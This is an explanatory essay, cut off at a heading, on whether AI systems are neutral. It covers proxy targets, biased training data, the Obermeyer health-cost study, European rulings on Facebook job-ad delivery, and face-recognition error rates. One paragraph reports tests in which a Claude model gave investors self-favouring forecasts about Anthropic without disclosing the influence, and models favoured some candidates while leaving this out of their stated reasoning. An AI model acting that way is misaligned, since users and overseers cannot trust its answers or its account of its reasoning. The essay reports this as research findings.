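# Are AI systems neutral? Training data, design choices and the harm done by categories

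## What it would mean for an AI system to be neutral

Developers, public bodies and buyers often describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems as neutral or objective, including programs that rank job applicants, pick out benefit claims for investigation, order search results or answer questions about politics. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way". Kate Crawford, a critic of the industry, wrote in 2021 that AI is not neutral. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) quotes both. People in this debate often use "neutral" to mean different things, so the two statements may not conflict. A system can be neutral in one sense and clearly not in another, and knowing how it produces its answers helps to explain why.

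### Learning from labelled examples

Suppose a delivery company wants a program to sort CVs for the post of depot supervisor. No record shows who will be a good supervisor, but the company's files do contain the rating that a manager gave each past hire after a year. So the developers make "rated good after one year" their target, the quantity they train the model to predict. The rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. Such proxies are common. AI Myths' *AI can be objective/unbiased*, a web guide for general readers, gives the example of video recommendations, where designers want to promote good content but cannot measure "good", so they use clicks instead.

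The developers then collect the files of 4,000 past hires. Each file supplies some features, the pieces of information that the model uses as input, such as years spent supervising and years out of work. It also supplies a label, the answer for that person: 1 if the manager gave a good rating, 0 if not. The training program starts with arbitrary weights on the features, works out a score for every past hire, compares the scores with the labels, and nudges the weights in whichever direction shrinks the total error. It does this over and over until more nudging stops helping. The weights that remain, with the formula that combines them, are the model. With only two features it might look like this:

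z = −1 + 0.4 × (years supervising) − 0.8 × (years out of work)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts z to a number between 0 and 1, so the company can read the score as an estimated probability of a good rating. An applicant with five years of supervising and no gap gets 0.73, while an otherwise identical applicant with one year out of work gets 0.55. If the company interviews only applicants who score above 0.6, the second applicant doesn't get an interview because of that year.

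Nobody at the company decided that a year out of work should lower a candidate's score by twice as much as a year of supervising raises it. The model learned that weight from the labels, because past hires with gaps had worse ratings. The developers didn't include sex as a feature either. But if more of the women than the men had taken time out to raise children, "years out of work" partly indicates a person's sex. That makes it a proxy in the word's other sense, a stand-in for a characteristic the model isn't given.

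Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained the same way on a vastly larger scale. They learn to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and the label comes from the text itself. Developers then train the models further on judgements of their answers.

### Four things people mean by "neutral"

Neutrality can mean that a system's design is free of value judgements. Phillips-Brown puts this more precisely, saying that a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in how it delivers its results. A search engine, for example, aims at relevant results. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion after finding that its search engine unfairly favoured the company's own shopping service over competitors. The outside value in that case was the company's income.

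Phillips-Brown thinks that a scrupulous search company would also fail to be neutral. Suppose one web page explains in detail how hurricanes form and discusses an obscure storm, while another briefly covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The first is more informative and the second deals with a better-known storm. Both qualities are part of relevance, but the idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each should count, so some other value has to settle the ranking. Phillips-Brown grants that the searcher's purpose sometimes settles it, but gives the example of a child who types in "hurricanes" out of simple curiosity and has no such purpose. Employers do have purposes, but these may not settle how much each quality should count either. A good supervisor gets the vans out on time, keeps staff from leaving and prevents accidents, and few companies could say how many late vans they would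 accept to keep one driver. Where the company has no answer, the choice of target sets the trade-off. On Phillips-Brown's view, neutrality in this sense is neither good nor bad in itself, and what matters is which values play a role, and how.

A second meaning of neutral is that the system is equally accurate across groups. This can be measured, though there is more than one measure of accuracy and they can give conflicting results. If the CV tool predicts managers' ratings equally well for women and men, but the managers rate women lower for the same work, the tool will pass this test and still reproduce the difference. Using those ratings as the target treats a manager's opinion as the definition of good work, a judgement the developers may never have noticed making.

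Neutrality can also mean even-handedness between contested views, which people mostly ask of chatbots. By this standard, matched requests from opposing political sides should get help of equal quality. The CV tool expresses no views, so the standard hardly applies to it. A chatbot could meet the standard and still answer worse in some dialects than in others. Its developers would also have had to decide which questions are contested and which are settled, so designing a system to be even-handed requires value judgements.

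Finally, people call a system neutral to mean that it is only a tool whose effects depend on its user. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, reports Noam Chomsky's comparison of technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The CV tool is a little like that, since the company could use its scores to turn people away or to decide whom to offer extra training. But if the scores are too low for people who took time out to raise children, they are too low for both uses, and a well-meaning user who doesn't know this will act on the wrong scores.

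### Biased by what standard

Some people use "bias" as a description and others as a reproach, which Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, think has hampered the debate. They use the word in an older, plainer sense, to mean deviation from a standard. A statistical bias departs from a statistical standard, such as the true figure for a population, a moral bias from a moral norm, and a legal bias from the law. In the US figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are statistically biased relative to the population. Whether either reveals a moral bias depends on how the gap arose and what the distribution ought to be, neither of which can be determined from the figures alone.

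The standard also depends on where people mean to use the system. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh. The car may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but it is biased relative to driving in the United States as a whole, because it learned only one city's driving habits.

Some statistical biases are deliberate and useful. Many training methods include regularisation, typically a penalty on large weights to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the sample. The penalty pulls the model away from what the data alone would give, but it often improves predictions on new cases.

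A deliberate bias can also cancel an unwanted one. Suppose the managers at one depot marked women half a grade too low. Developers who know this can raise those ratings before training. The resulting model is statistically biased relative to the company's records but closer to how people actually worked. Danks and London point out that this correction requires knowing the nature of the distortion, and probably few companies could measure their managers' prejudice that precisely. The correction also uses sex, a protected characteristic, meaning a trait on which the law restricts differential treatment. If the law forbids a model to use such a trait and the trait carries statistical information, Danks and London argue that developers must either break the legal standard or accept a statistical error, so no version of the system is unbiased by every standard. They call it "uninformative" to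 say only that an algorithm is biased, and saying only that it is neutral is equally uninformative.

An older division, which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 1996, sorts biases by origin. They already used "bias" as a moral term, defining a biased computer system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) describes their three types of bias, which the CV tool can illustrate.

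- Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes older than the system, and mostly slips in without anyone intending it. The managers' low ratings of women are an example.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, or from forcing something human into numbers. The software that reads dates off CVs might have no way to record unpaid care for a relative, and so enter it as a year out of work.
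- Emergent bias appears in use, typically some time after the design is complete, when knowledge or values change or the users differ from those the designers assumed. Say the company opens depots in a country with compulsory military service, and the model counts the service as a gap.

Simon and colleagues report the criticism that research on fairness in machine learning focuses on pre-existing bias and neglects the other two kinds. A developer who reports that the historical ratings are unbiased has not yet addressed possible bias from the date-reading software or the new depots.

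### Pitt, Winner and the overpass

Some philosophers think it is confused to talk of a system containing values. Joseph Pitt gave the fullest defence of that position in 2014, and Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs his argument in two premises. The first is that if artefacts contain values in any sense worth discussing, people must be able to identify those values in them by observation. The second is that people cannot do this. It follows that artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense. Pitt asks the reader to point to the value in the blueprint of an overpass, where the clearance and the depth of the roadbed are just numbers. He also asks whose value it would be, since a university stadium means prestige to the president and a career to the players.

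The overpass example comes from Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, had some two hundred low bridges built on Long Island, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Twelve-foot buses could not pass under them, so according to Winner, poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on buses could not easily get to Jones Beach. Historians have since disputed the story, but Winner's argument does not depend on it. The same essay has a better example, in which nobody planned the harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. By "politics" Winner means arrangements of power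 and authority, and the harvester changed those arrangements regardless of who drove it.

The harvester is the closer parallel to a trained model. The weight of −0.8 on a year out of work sends parents to the bottom of the pile even though it doesn't reflect anyone's dislike of them. Winner also makes the stronger claim that a few technologies, above all the atom bomb, require a rigid chain of command wherever they exist. That claim does not apply to the CV tool, because the same method trained on different labels would rank people differently.

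Pitt is right to ask for evidence, and right that looking at a model's numbers reveals no values. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues that critics must show that the design itself gives good reason to expect effects in line with some value. Anyone with access to a model that scores CVs can try to show this by submitting two CVs that differ only in an employment gap and comparing the scores.

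Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, ran tests of this kind on language models. In one, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose the influence. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such shift. *Value Leakage* cites hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks (2025) as the closest earlier result. In those tests, models favoured female and Black candidates without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Betley and colleagues often infer the "values" from whatever best explains the answers, which they admit can be wrong, and many of the effects are small. Still, the investor wanted an accurate forecast whichever company was named, so the difference is hard to explain by the user's purposes.

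Heyndels replies to Pitt more generally that a purely physical description of an artefact leaves out what makes it an artefact, namely what it is for. The CV tool has no values when described as a list of weights, but it has several obvious ones when described as a device for deciding whom to interview by predicting what managers will think of them. Heyndels also notes that because Pitt's thesis is that artefacts *cannot* embody values, a single clear case refutes it, though plenty of technologies may still be neutral. The question therefore has to be argued system by system, and Pitt's insistence that people do the choosing helps here because it gives investigators a reason to look for the choices.

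### The choices to examine

Winner observed that the room for choice is greatest when a technology is new, and shrinks as equipment, investment and habit harden around it. Retraining a model is cheaper than raising a bridge, but the archive of ratings behind it and the staff's habit of trusting the score are harder to replace. A person judging a claim of neutrality can therefore take the choices in roughly the order in which people make them:

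1. Whether to build the system at all. What decision will it change, and how do people make that decision now?
2. The target. What exactly does the model predict, and what does that stand in for?
3. The training data. Whose records are these, from what place and time, and who is missing?
4. The categories and labels. Who drew up the categories, who assigned people to them, and what did the form have no box for?
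5. The features and the model. What information goes in, which features are proxies for characteristics left out, and what did the developers tell the training program to minimise?
6. The threshold. At what score does somebody act, and on whom do the mistakes fall? Every setting trades one kind of error against another, so a value judgement enters here however good the scores are.
7. The use. Are these the people and the place the developers had in mind, and do the staff who read the score know what it estimates?

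## Choosing what the system should predict

The delivery company trained its model on managers' ratings because those were what its files contained. Most developers are in the same position. A hospital wants to know which patients are sick enough to need extra help, a court wants to know who will commit another crime, and a school district wants to know who teaches well. No database records these things directly, so developers use a substitute that is available, such as medical bills, arrests or test scores.

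### Constructs and proxies

Social scientists call an abstraction like health need or good teaching a construct. They can't observe it, so they infer it from things they can observe, which requires assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its measure. They think computer scientists tend to overlook this mismatch by treating the two as the same thing.

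Using income as a proxy for a person's social and economic status assumes that status depends on income alone, which is wrong for an artist with inherited wealth and few sales. It also assumes that the recorded income is correct. A system can get income wrong without machine learning and without anyone intending it. Human Rights Watch found that the UK's Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window that began when the person applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit as a result.

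More data does not cure a bad measure. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height, which is about as easy to measure as anything:

recorded height = true height + error

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. The errors on dating websites don't average out, because both sexes exaggerate their height and men exaggerate more. If men add 2 cm on average and women add 0.5 cm, a model trained on ten million profiles will learn a very precise estimate of the sex difference that is 1.5 cm too large.

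A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to capture. It is reliable if it gives similar results when the thing being measured has not changed. Many US school districts have scored teachers by the change in their students' test results. One such model gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly ever changes that much in a year, so the score probably reflected something else as well. A measure can also be perfectly reliable and still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high.

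Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and break it into seven aspects. A measure should look plausible, cover everything relevant and nothing else, and agree with other sound measures of the same construct. It should not track unrelated things. It should predict facts that the construct ought to predict but the developers did not build in, and it should support what people already have good reason to believe about the construct. The seventh aspect is what happens when an institution uses the measure.

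COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, shows why a measure needs several checks. Its developers define reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. That definition misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. COMPAS scores would probably agree well with those of other risk tools, but this would be little evidence that they measure reoffending accurately, because many of those tools also rely on arrests.

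The standard check in machine learning doesn't help here either. Developers train the model on some of the records and test how well it predicts the labels on the rest. If arrests are a poor record of crime, they are equally poor in the test records. Developers can therefore learn from an excellent score only that the model predicts arrests.

The same problem now affects the tests that developers run on language models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's categories to the use of one language model to grade another's answers, where the grade stands in for the quality of the answer. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity has still received little attention in AI evaluation. A developer who cites a high score on a fairness test as evidence of neutrality therefore has to show that the test measures fairness.

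### Predicting cost to find the sick

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Insurers and hospitals run care-management programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so many use a commercial algorithm to choose the patients. The designers of such algorithms assume that patients with the greatest need will benefit most, and that they will also cost the most. They therefore train the algorithm to predict this year's cost from last year's insurance claims, rather than to predict benefit or need.

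*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product of this type. It used the 2013 to 2015 records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital. The study was possible because the records contained the algorithm's scores alongside the patients' diagnoses, test results and bills, so the researchers could compare the scores with illness as well as with cost. The algorithm did not use race as a feature. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

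The score predicted cost well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm would have passed a test that defined neutrality as equal accuracy across groups in predicting cost. But at the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness than white patients with the same score.

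The two results fit together because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Unequal access to care is the main explanation. A patient who can't take a morning off work, lives far from a clinic, or has learned to distrust doctors gets less care and so costs less. Suppose each condition adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs and $1,600 to a Black patient's. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will both cost $8,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score, even though the Black patient is sicker.

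Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated how much this mattered. They started with the group the hospital would put forward automatically and compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two, and they repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure comes from this simulation, which used information about illness that the algorithm was not trained to predict, though people often quote it as the result of a corrected algorithm.

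Changing the target reduced the disparity by less than that, but still substantially. The researchers trained new models on the same features and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also approached the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients in that sample had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

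The improved target is still a proxy. A chronic condition is recorded only after a doctor diagnoses it, so counting conditions probably also understates illness among people who rarely get to see a doctor. It is a better proxy than spending because someone checked it and because diagnoses are more closely related to illness.

Employers have the same difficulty measuring merit. In July 2026, Meta employees sued the company over layoffs. They allege that its AI tools scored staff on their activity and so gave lower scores to people on protected leave, who had less activity to measure (Curl, 2026, *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs*). The judge declined to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). If the employees are right, the score could count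 activity accurately without measuring how well someone on sick leave does the job.

### Who sees a job advert on Facebook

Facebook's advertising system has a different sort of target. When an employer pays to place an advert, the system decides which users will see it, partly by learning from what people click on. If women have clicked on adverts for nursery work more often than men, showing the next one to women will bring in more clicks, so the system can learn to favour women without anyone programming it to treat nursery work as women's work.

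A small difference in behaviour can lead to a large difference in who hears about a job. In a simplified example, an advert for a nursery teacher could be shown to 10,000 women, 3% of whom would click on it, and 10,000 men, 1% of whom would. The employer's budget pays for 10,000 showings. A system that uses only each user's sex and is designed to get as many clicks as possible will show the advert to all the women and none of the men. It gets 300 clicks, whereas an even split would have got 200, and the 100 men who would have clicked never see the advert. The real system uses much more information than sex, so its results should be less extreme, but maximising clicks still pushes it towards showing the advert to more women.

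The campaign group Global Witness tested the system by paying for job adverts in several countries and looking at who saw them. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with a lawyer for the Dutch complainants, reports that the group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and gave them gender-neutral pictures and wording. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across the countries, men made up 90.9% of viewers of adverts for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of viewers of adverts for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher. The mix of men and women on Facebook can't explain both results, because they skew in opposite directions.

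Two European equality bodies have since ruled on this evidence. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish company, which offers Facebook in Europe, had committed prohibited indirect gender discrimination. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute reasoned that the tests established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. It also reasoned that because the algorithm can promote stereotyping unless someone monitors it, Meta must investigate how far this happens and take measures against it. The complainants had also looked for age discrimination, but the Institute found none, according to the lawyer in the Anadolu interview.

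France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, according to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). Women made up 94% of the people who saw an advert for a job in early childhood care, and men made up 85% of those who saw one for a pilot. Under a French law of 2008, indirect discrimination is a rule or practice that appears neutral but is likely to put some people at a particular disadvantage compared with others. Complainants can use statistics to show the disadvantage. The watchdog found that both sexes lose opportunities, and that women may lose more if the jobs they don't see pay better. It gave Meta three months to make its job adverts non-discriminatory, though its decisions are not binding. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

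A Meta spokesperson defended the system to Global Witness, saying it tries to show people "ads they will be most interested in". Meta also says it doesn't allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender. Both statements may well be true, but the ban only restricts what advertisers can choose, and the skew appeared in adverts whose buyers had not asked for it. According to the complainants' lawyer, Meta accepted at the Dutch hearing that its algorithm uses gender among other data.

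The appeal to interest is harder to dismiss, since employers pay for responses and an even split between men and women would bring in fewer. That would be reason enough to accept a skew in adverts for shoes or holidays. But an average difference in interest between men and women is a poor reason to keep a job advert from a particular man who wants the job. A prediction that he is less likely to click doesn't show whether he could do the work, and he can't correct it by clicking on an advert he never sees. Meta has the delivery records and could identify which part of the system produced the skew, which the outside tests cannot do. So once those tests have shown a disparity, it is reasonable to put the burden of explaining it on the company.

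### Should anyone predict this at all?

Both cases leave open the possibility that a better target would fix the problem. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that it would in general. The paper covers any system that uses machine learning to predict an individual's future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. It treats such systems as illegitimate unless the developer can show how a particular one avoids a set of recurring flaws. The 2024 journal version argues that the approach fails by developers' own standards, because these flaws undermine their claims that the systems are accurate, fair and efficient.

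The mismatch between target and construct is one of seven objections. Some others concern the data. Training records rarely match the setting where people use the model, and differences in performance between groups are hard to remove by adjusting the algorithm. Social outcomes may also be too unpredictable for any model to forecast well, and people change their behaviour to suit the score. Giving people a proper way to contest decisions takes staff and time, which uses up much of the promised saving.

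The objection that goes deepest is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a care programme has one place left. Without the programme, Ana has a 60% chance of going into hospital next year, and with it she has a 58% chance. For Ben the figures are 30% and 15%. A model that perfectly predicts hospital admission will rank Ana first, but the place would do Ben far more good. To rank people by benefit, the developers would need

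benefit = outcome without help − outcome with help

and for any one person they can observe only one of the two. No archive contains the difference. The usual way to estimate it is to offer the programme to some eligible people at random and compare the results, which is slower and more expensive than training a model on old records. This also means that the care-management algorithm would have had a problem even if its target had been illness, because the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones whom extra appointments help most.

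The best reply is that somebody has to decide anyway. A programme with 500 places and 5,000 candidates will turn most of them away. Doctors who choose among them are also making predictions, from memory and with proxies that nobody has written down. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the cost algorithm because it had an explicit target and a stored score for every patient, and they could then show the manufacturer how to remove most of the disparity by changing the label. Discovering that a few hundred doctors have been treating spending as a sign of need is much harder, and correcting it is harder still. On this view, the target mismatch is a reason to choose targets more carefully.

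This reply has force, but it requires comparing the decisions people make with the model to the decisions they would otherwise make, and developers often lack the evidence to do that. A good result on held-back records doesn't provide it. There are also alternatives besides unaided judgement. A programme could admit everyone with three or more chronic conditions, or draw lots among those who qualify, and a court worried about missed hearings could send every defendant a reminder instead of predicting who will fail to appear. The reply seems strongest where a system hands out help and the outcome can be measured in much the same way for everyone. It is much weaker where a system detains or penalises people for what they have not yet done.

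So "illegitimate by default" makes most sense as a rule that the developer has to produce the evidence. Developers can do that, and some probably will. All four critics have since written a paper with a larger group of researchers (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* proposes that people who build and assess these systems should look beyond the prediction to the decision it informs and to what happens afterwards. The developer of a care-management algorithm would then have to report whether patients got better, however accurate the score was.

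### Questions to ask of a target

Anyone judging a claim of neutrality can ask the following about the target. Most of the answers require data from outside the model.

- **What would the institution measure if it could measure anything?** It helps to write this down before looking at the available records. The delivery company could then see how much of its list a manager's rating leaves out.
- **Who had to act before the record could exist?** An arrest requires a police officer and a bill requires an appointment. Amsterdam's welfare model had a target that people still dispute, whether an application was "investigation-worthy". Where the people who act treat groups differently, the label will differ too.
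- **Do people with the same score differ on a second measure?** This is the test that exposed the cost algorithm. It needs a measure that does not share the target's weakness, so arrests cannot check a model trained on arrests.
- **Who would get selected under another reasonable target?** Developers can train two or three versions on the same features and compare the people at the top. If the lists differ greatly, the choice of target is doing much of the deciding, and the institution should be able to defend it.
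- **Does a high score pick out the people for whom the decision would make a difference?** If nobody has tested this with an experiment or something close to one, the developer does not know.
- **Could the system's own decisions produce the outcome it predicts?** A prediction that brings about its own outcome will look accurate in the next year's records.
- **How well does the present method do?** The answer may be worse than the model or better, but without it a figure for the model's accuracy gives no reason to adopt it.

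## Collecting the training data

After developers choose a target, they need records from which the model can learn it, and most use records that an institution already holds or that are already on the internet. The delivery company's files on its 4,000 past hires depend on who applied, whom the managers hired and how the company then treated them. Collecting more records of the same kind would correct some of the resulting errors and make the model more confident in others.

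### People missing from the data

Suppose the company installs a voice system so that drivers can log deliveries without typing. One driver in ten has an accent that hardly appears in the training recordings. The developers test the system on 10,000 spoken commands and report that it is 95% accurate.

| | Commands | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers with the rare accent | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
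| Other drivers | 9,000 | 200 | 2.2% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The overall figure is an average weighted by the size of each group:

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2.2% = 5%

The 95% figure is correct, but a tenth of the drivers suffer 60% of the errors. The figure also depends on who is in the test. If only 1% of the test commands came from drivers with the rare accent, the same system would score 97.5%.

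Training tends to produce this result because it minimises total error. An adjustment that removes 100 errors among the other drivers and adds 50 among those with the rare accent counts as an improvement. The model also has too few examples of the accent to learn which differences in sound matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives the extreme case of a system whose training photographs included only one Black person. The system would probably learn to associate dark skin with that individual, and would not learn to tell Black people apart.

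Developers can find the problem by calculating error rates for each group, if the test includes enough people. If the system makes six errors on 20 commands from the smaller group, the estimated error rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%.

Datasets often underrepresent some groups without anyone deciding to leave them out. Researchers built Labeled Faces in the Wild, long a standard test for face recognition, from captioned photographs in Yahoo news stories. The captions made it easy to identify people, but the people in the news were mostly white men. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that the set was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One system scored 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or sex. The paper also points out that many collectors use a face detector to select photographs, so faces that the detector tends to miss will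 be scarce in the dataset.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, the best-known study of the problem, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru wanted to test commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, but the existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned women. The makers of one US government set had intended it to be geographically diverse, but 59.4% of its 500 people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4%, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women.

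The researchers made their own set of portraits from the official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women and members with a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist gave each person a skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

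| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Measuring error rates by sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's program had an error rate of 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

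To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent in quality and included people of both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no other errors. None of the companies had disclosed its training data, so the study could not show that the errors came from people missing from that data. Better evidence came when Microsoft later balanced its datasets and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, quickly and dramatically improved its results for Black women. A follow-up audit found improvements at all three companies.

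The 34.7% error rate comes from a 2017 product that guessed people's sex and did not try to identify them, but people still quote it as an error rate for face recognition.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face-recognition programs convert each face into a list of numbers, score how similar two lists are, and report a match if the score is above a cutoff. They can miss a true match or wrongly match two different people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests hundreds of these programs, and the best have become very accurate on good photographs. In March 2026 the leading program missed about one in 500 true matches between police mugshots, with a cutoff so strict that it would wrongly match two different people only one time in a million. It missed about one in 30 when it compared kiosk pictures with visa photographs.

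False match rates still differ greatly between groups. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed NIST's March 2025 results for the ten best programs. On average, the false match rate was about 23 times as high for people from West Africa as for people from Eastern Europe, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. At the extremes, the top program wrongly matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65.

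These rates matter more when a program searches a list. If it makes n separate comparisons, each with a false match rate p, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a program compares a person with a list of 100 other people of the same sex, age group and region, the chance of at least one false match is 0.7% when the false match rate is one in 15,000 per comparison, and 87% when it is one in 50. A stricter cutoff would lower both figures, and some programs search differently, so this example shows only how quickly a difference in error rates can grow.

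The extreme comparison is unreliable, because narrow groups have few photographs and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds to the noise. Cameras also differ between countries, and a wrongly labelled visa photograph can look like a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a leading face-recognition company, told the Federation that racial differences in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. His company sells the technology, but it may also see conditions that NIST doesn't test. Even so, a 23-fold average across ten programs is too large to dismiss as noise. The leading programs have since changed, but Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences between groups remained in September 2026.

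The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's face-recognition software, which police forces use to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. When the right person was among those photographs, the software found them in more than 99% of searches. The *Summary* adds that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results, but it gives no rates. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports that, at one of the lower cutoffs, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women.

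The police were using old software, which was part of the problem. Cognitec had reached version 5.9 and said that its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Buyers therefore need to check which version a good test result covers.

Police inspectors returned to the subject in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that they found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that police made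 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match.

The government has a replacement facial recognition algorithm ready for police forces to adopt from 2027. In 2025 the Home Office said the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the algorithm "without bias", which is a much broader claim. The 2025 statement covers only particular cutoffs, and the old algorithm's demographic differences also depended on the cutoff.

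### Accurate records of an unfair past

Data can include everyone, contain no mistakes and still perpetuate past discrimination. Suppose the delivery company trains its model to predict promotion within three years instead of managers' ratings. The promotion records are accurate, but among equally capable supervisors, the regional director of the time promoted 30% of the men and 15% of the women. A model that learns this pattern will correctly predict that a woman is less likely to be promoted. If the company uses that prediction to decide whom to hire, it will turn women away because of how it treated them in the past.

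This differs from the problem of managers who rate women's work too low. A better measure of work could replace those inaccurate ratings, but the promotion records are accurate, as the bills behind the care-management algorithm presumably were.

A larger sample won't help, just as it didn't help with the exaggerated heights on dating websites. Testing on held-back records won't reveal the problem either, because the same director made those decisions. To find it, the company has to either know the history or compare the promotions with something the director didn't control, such as accident records or staff turnover at each depot.

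Text can also reflect past attitudes. Word2Vec, an early language tool, turns words into lists of numbers according to the words that appear near them. In 2016, researchers had it complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" and got "homemaker", an example Buolamwini and Gebru cite. The tool had picked up a real pattern in its training text. A historian studying attitudes to work might want that association, but a company ranking CVs would not. Developers can't determine from the data which use they should serve.

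### Outcomes nobody sees

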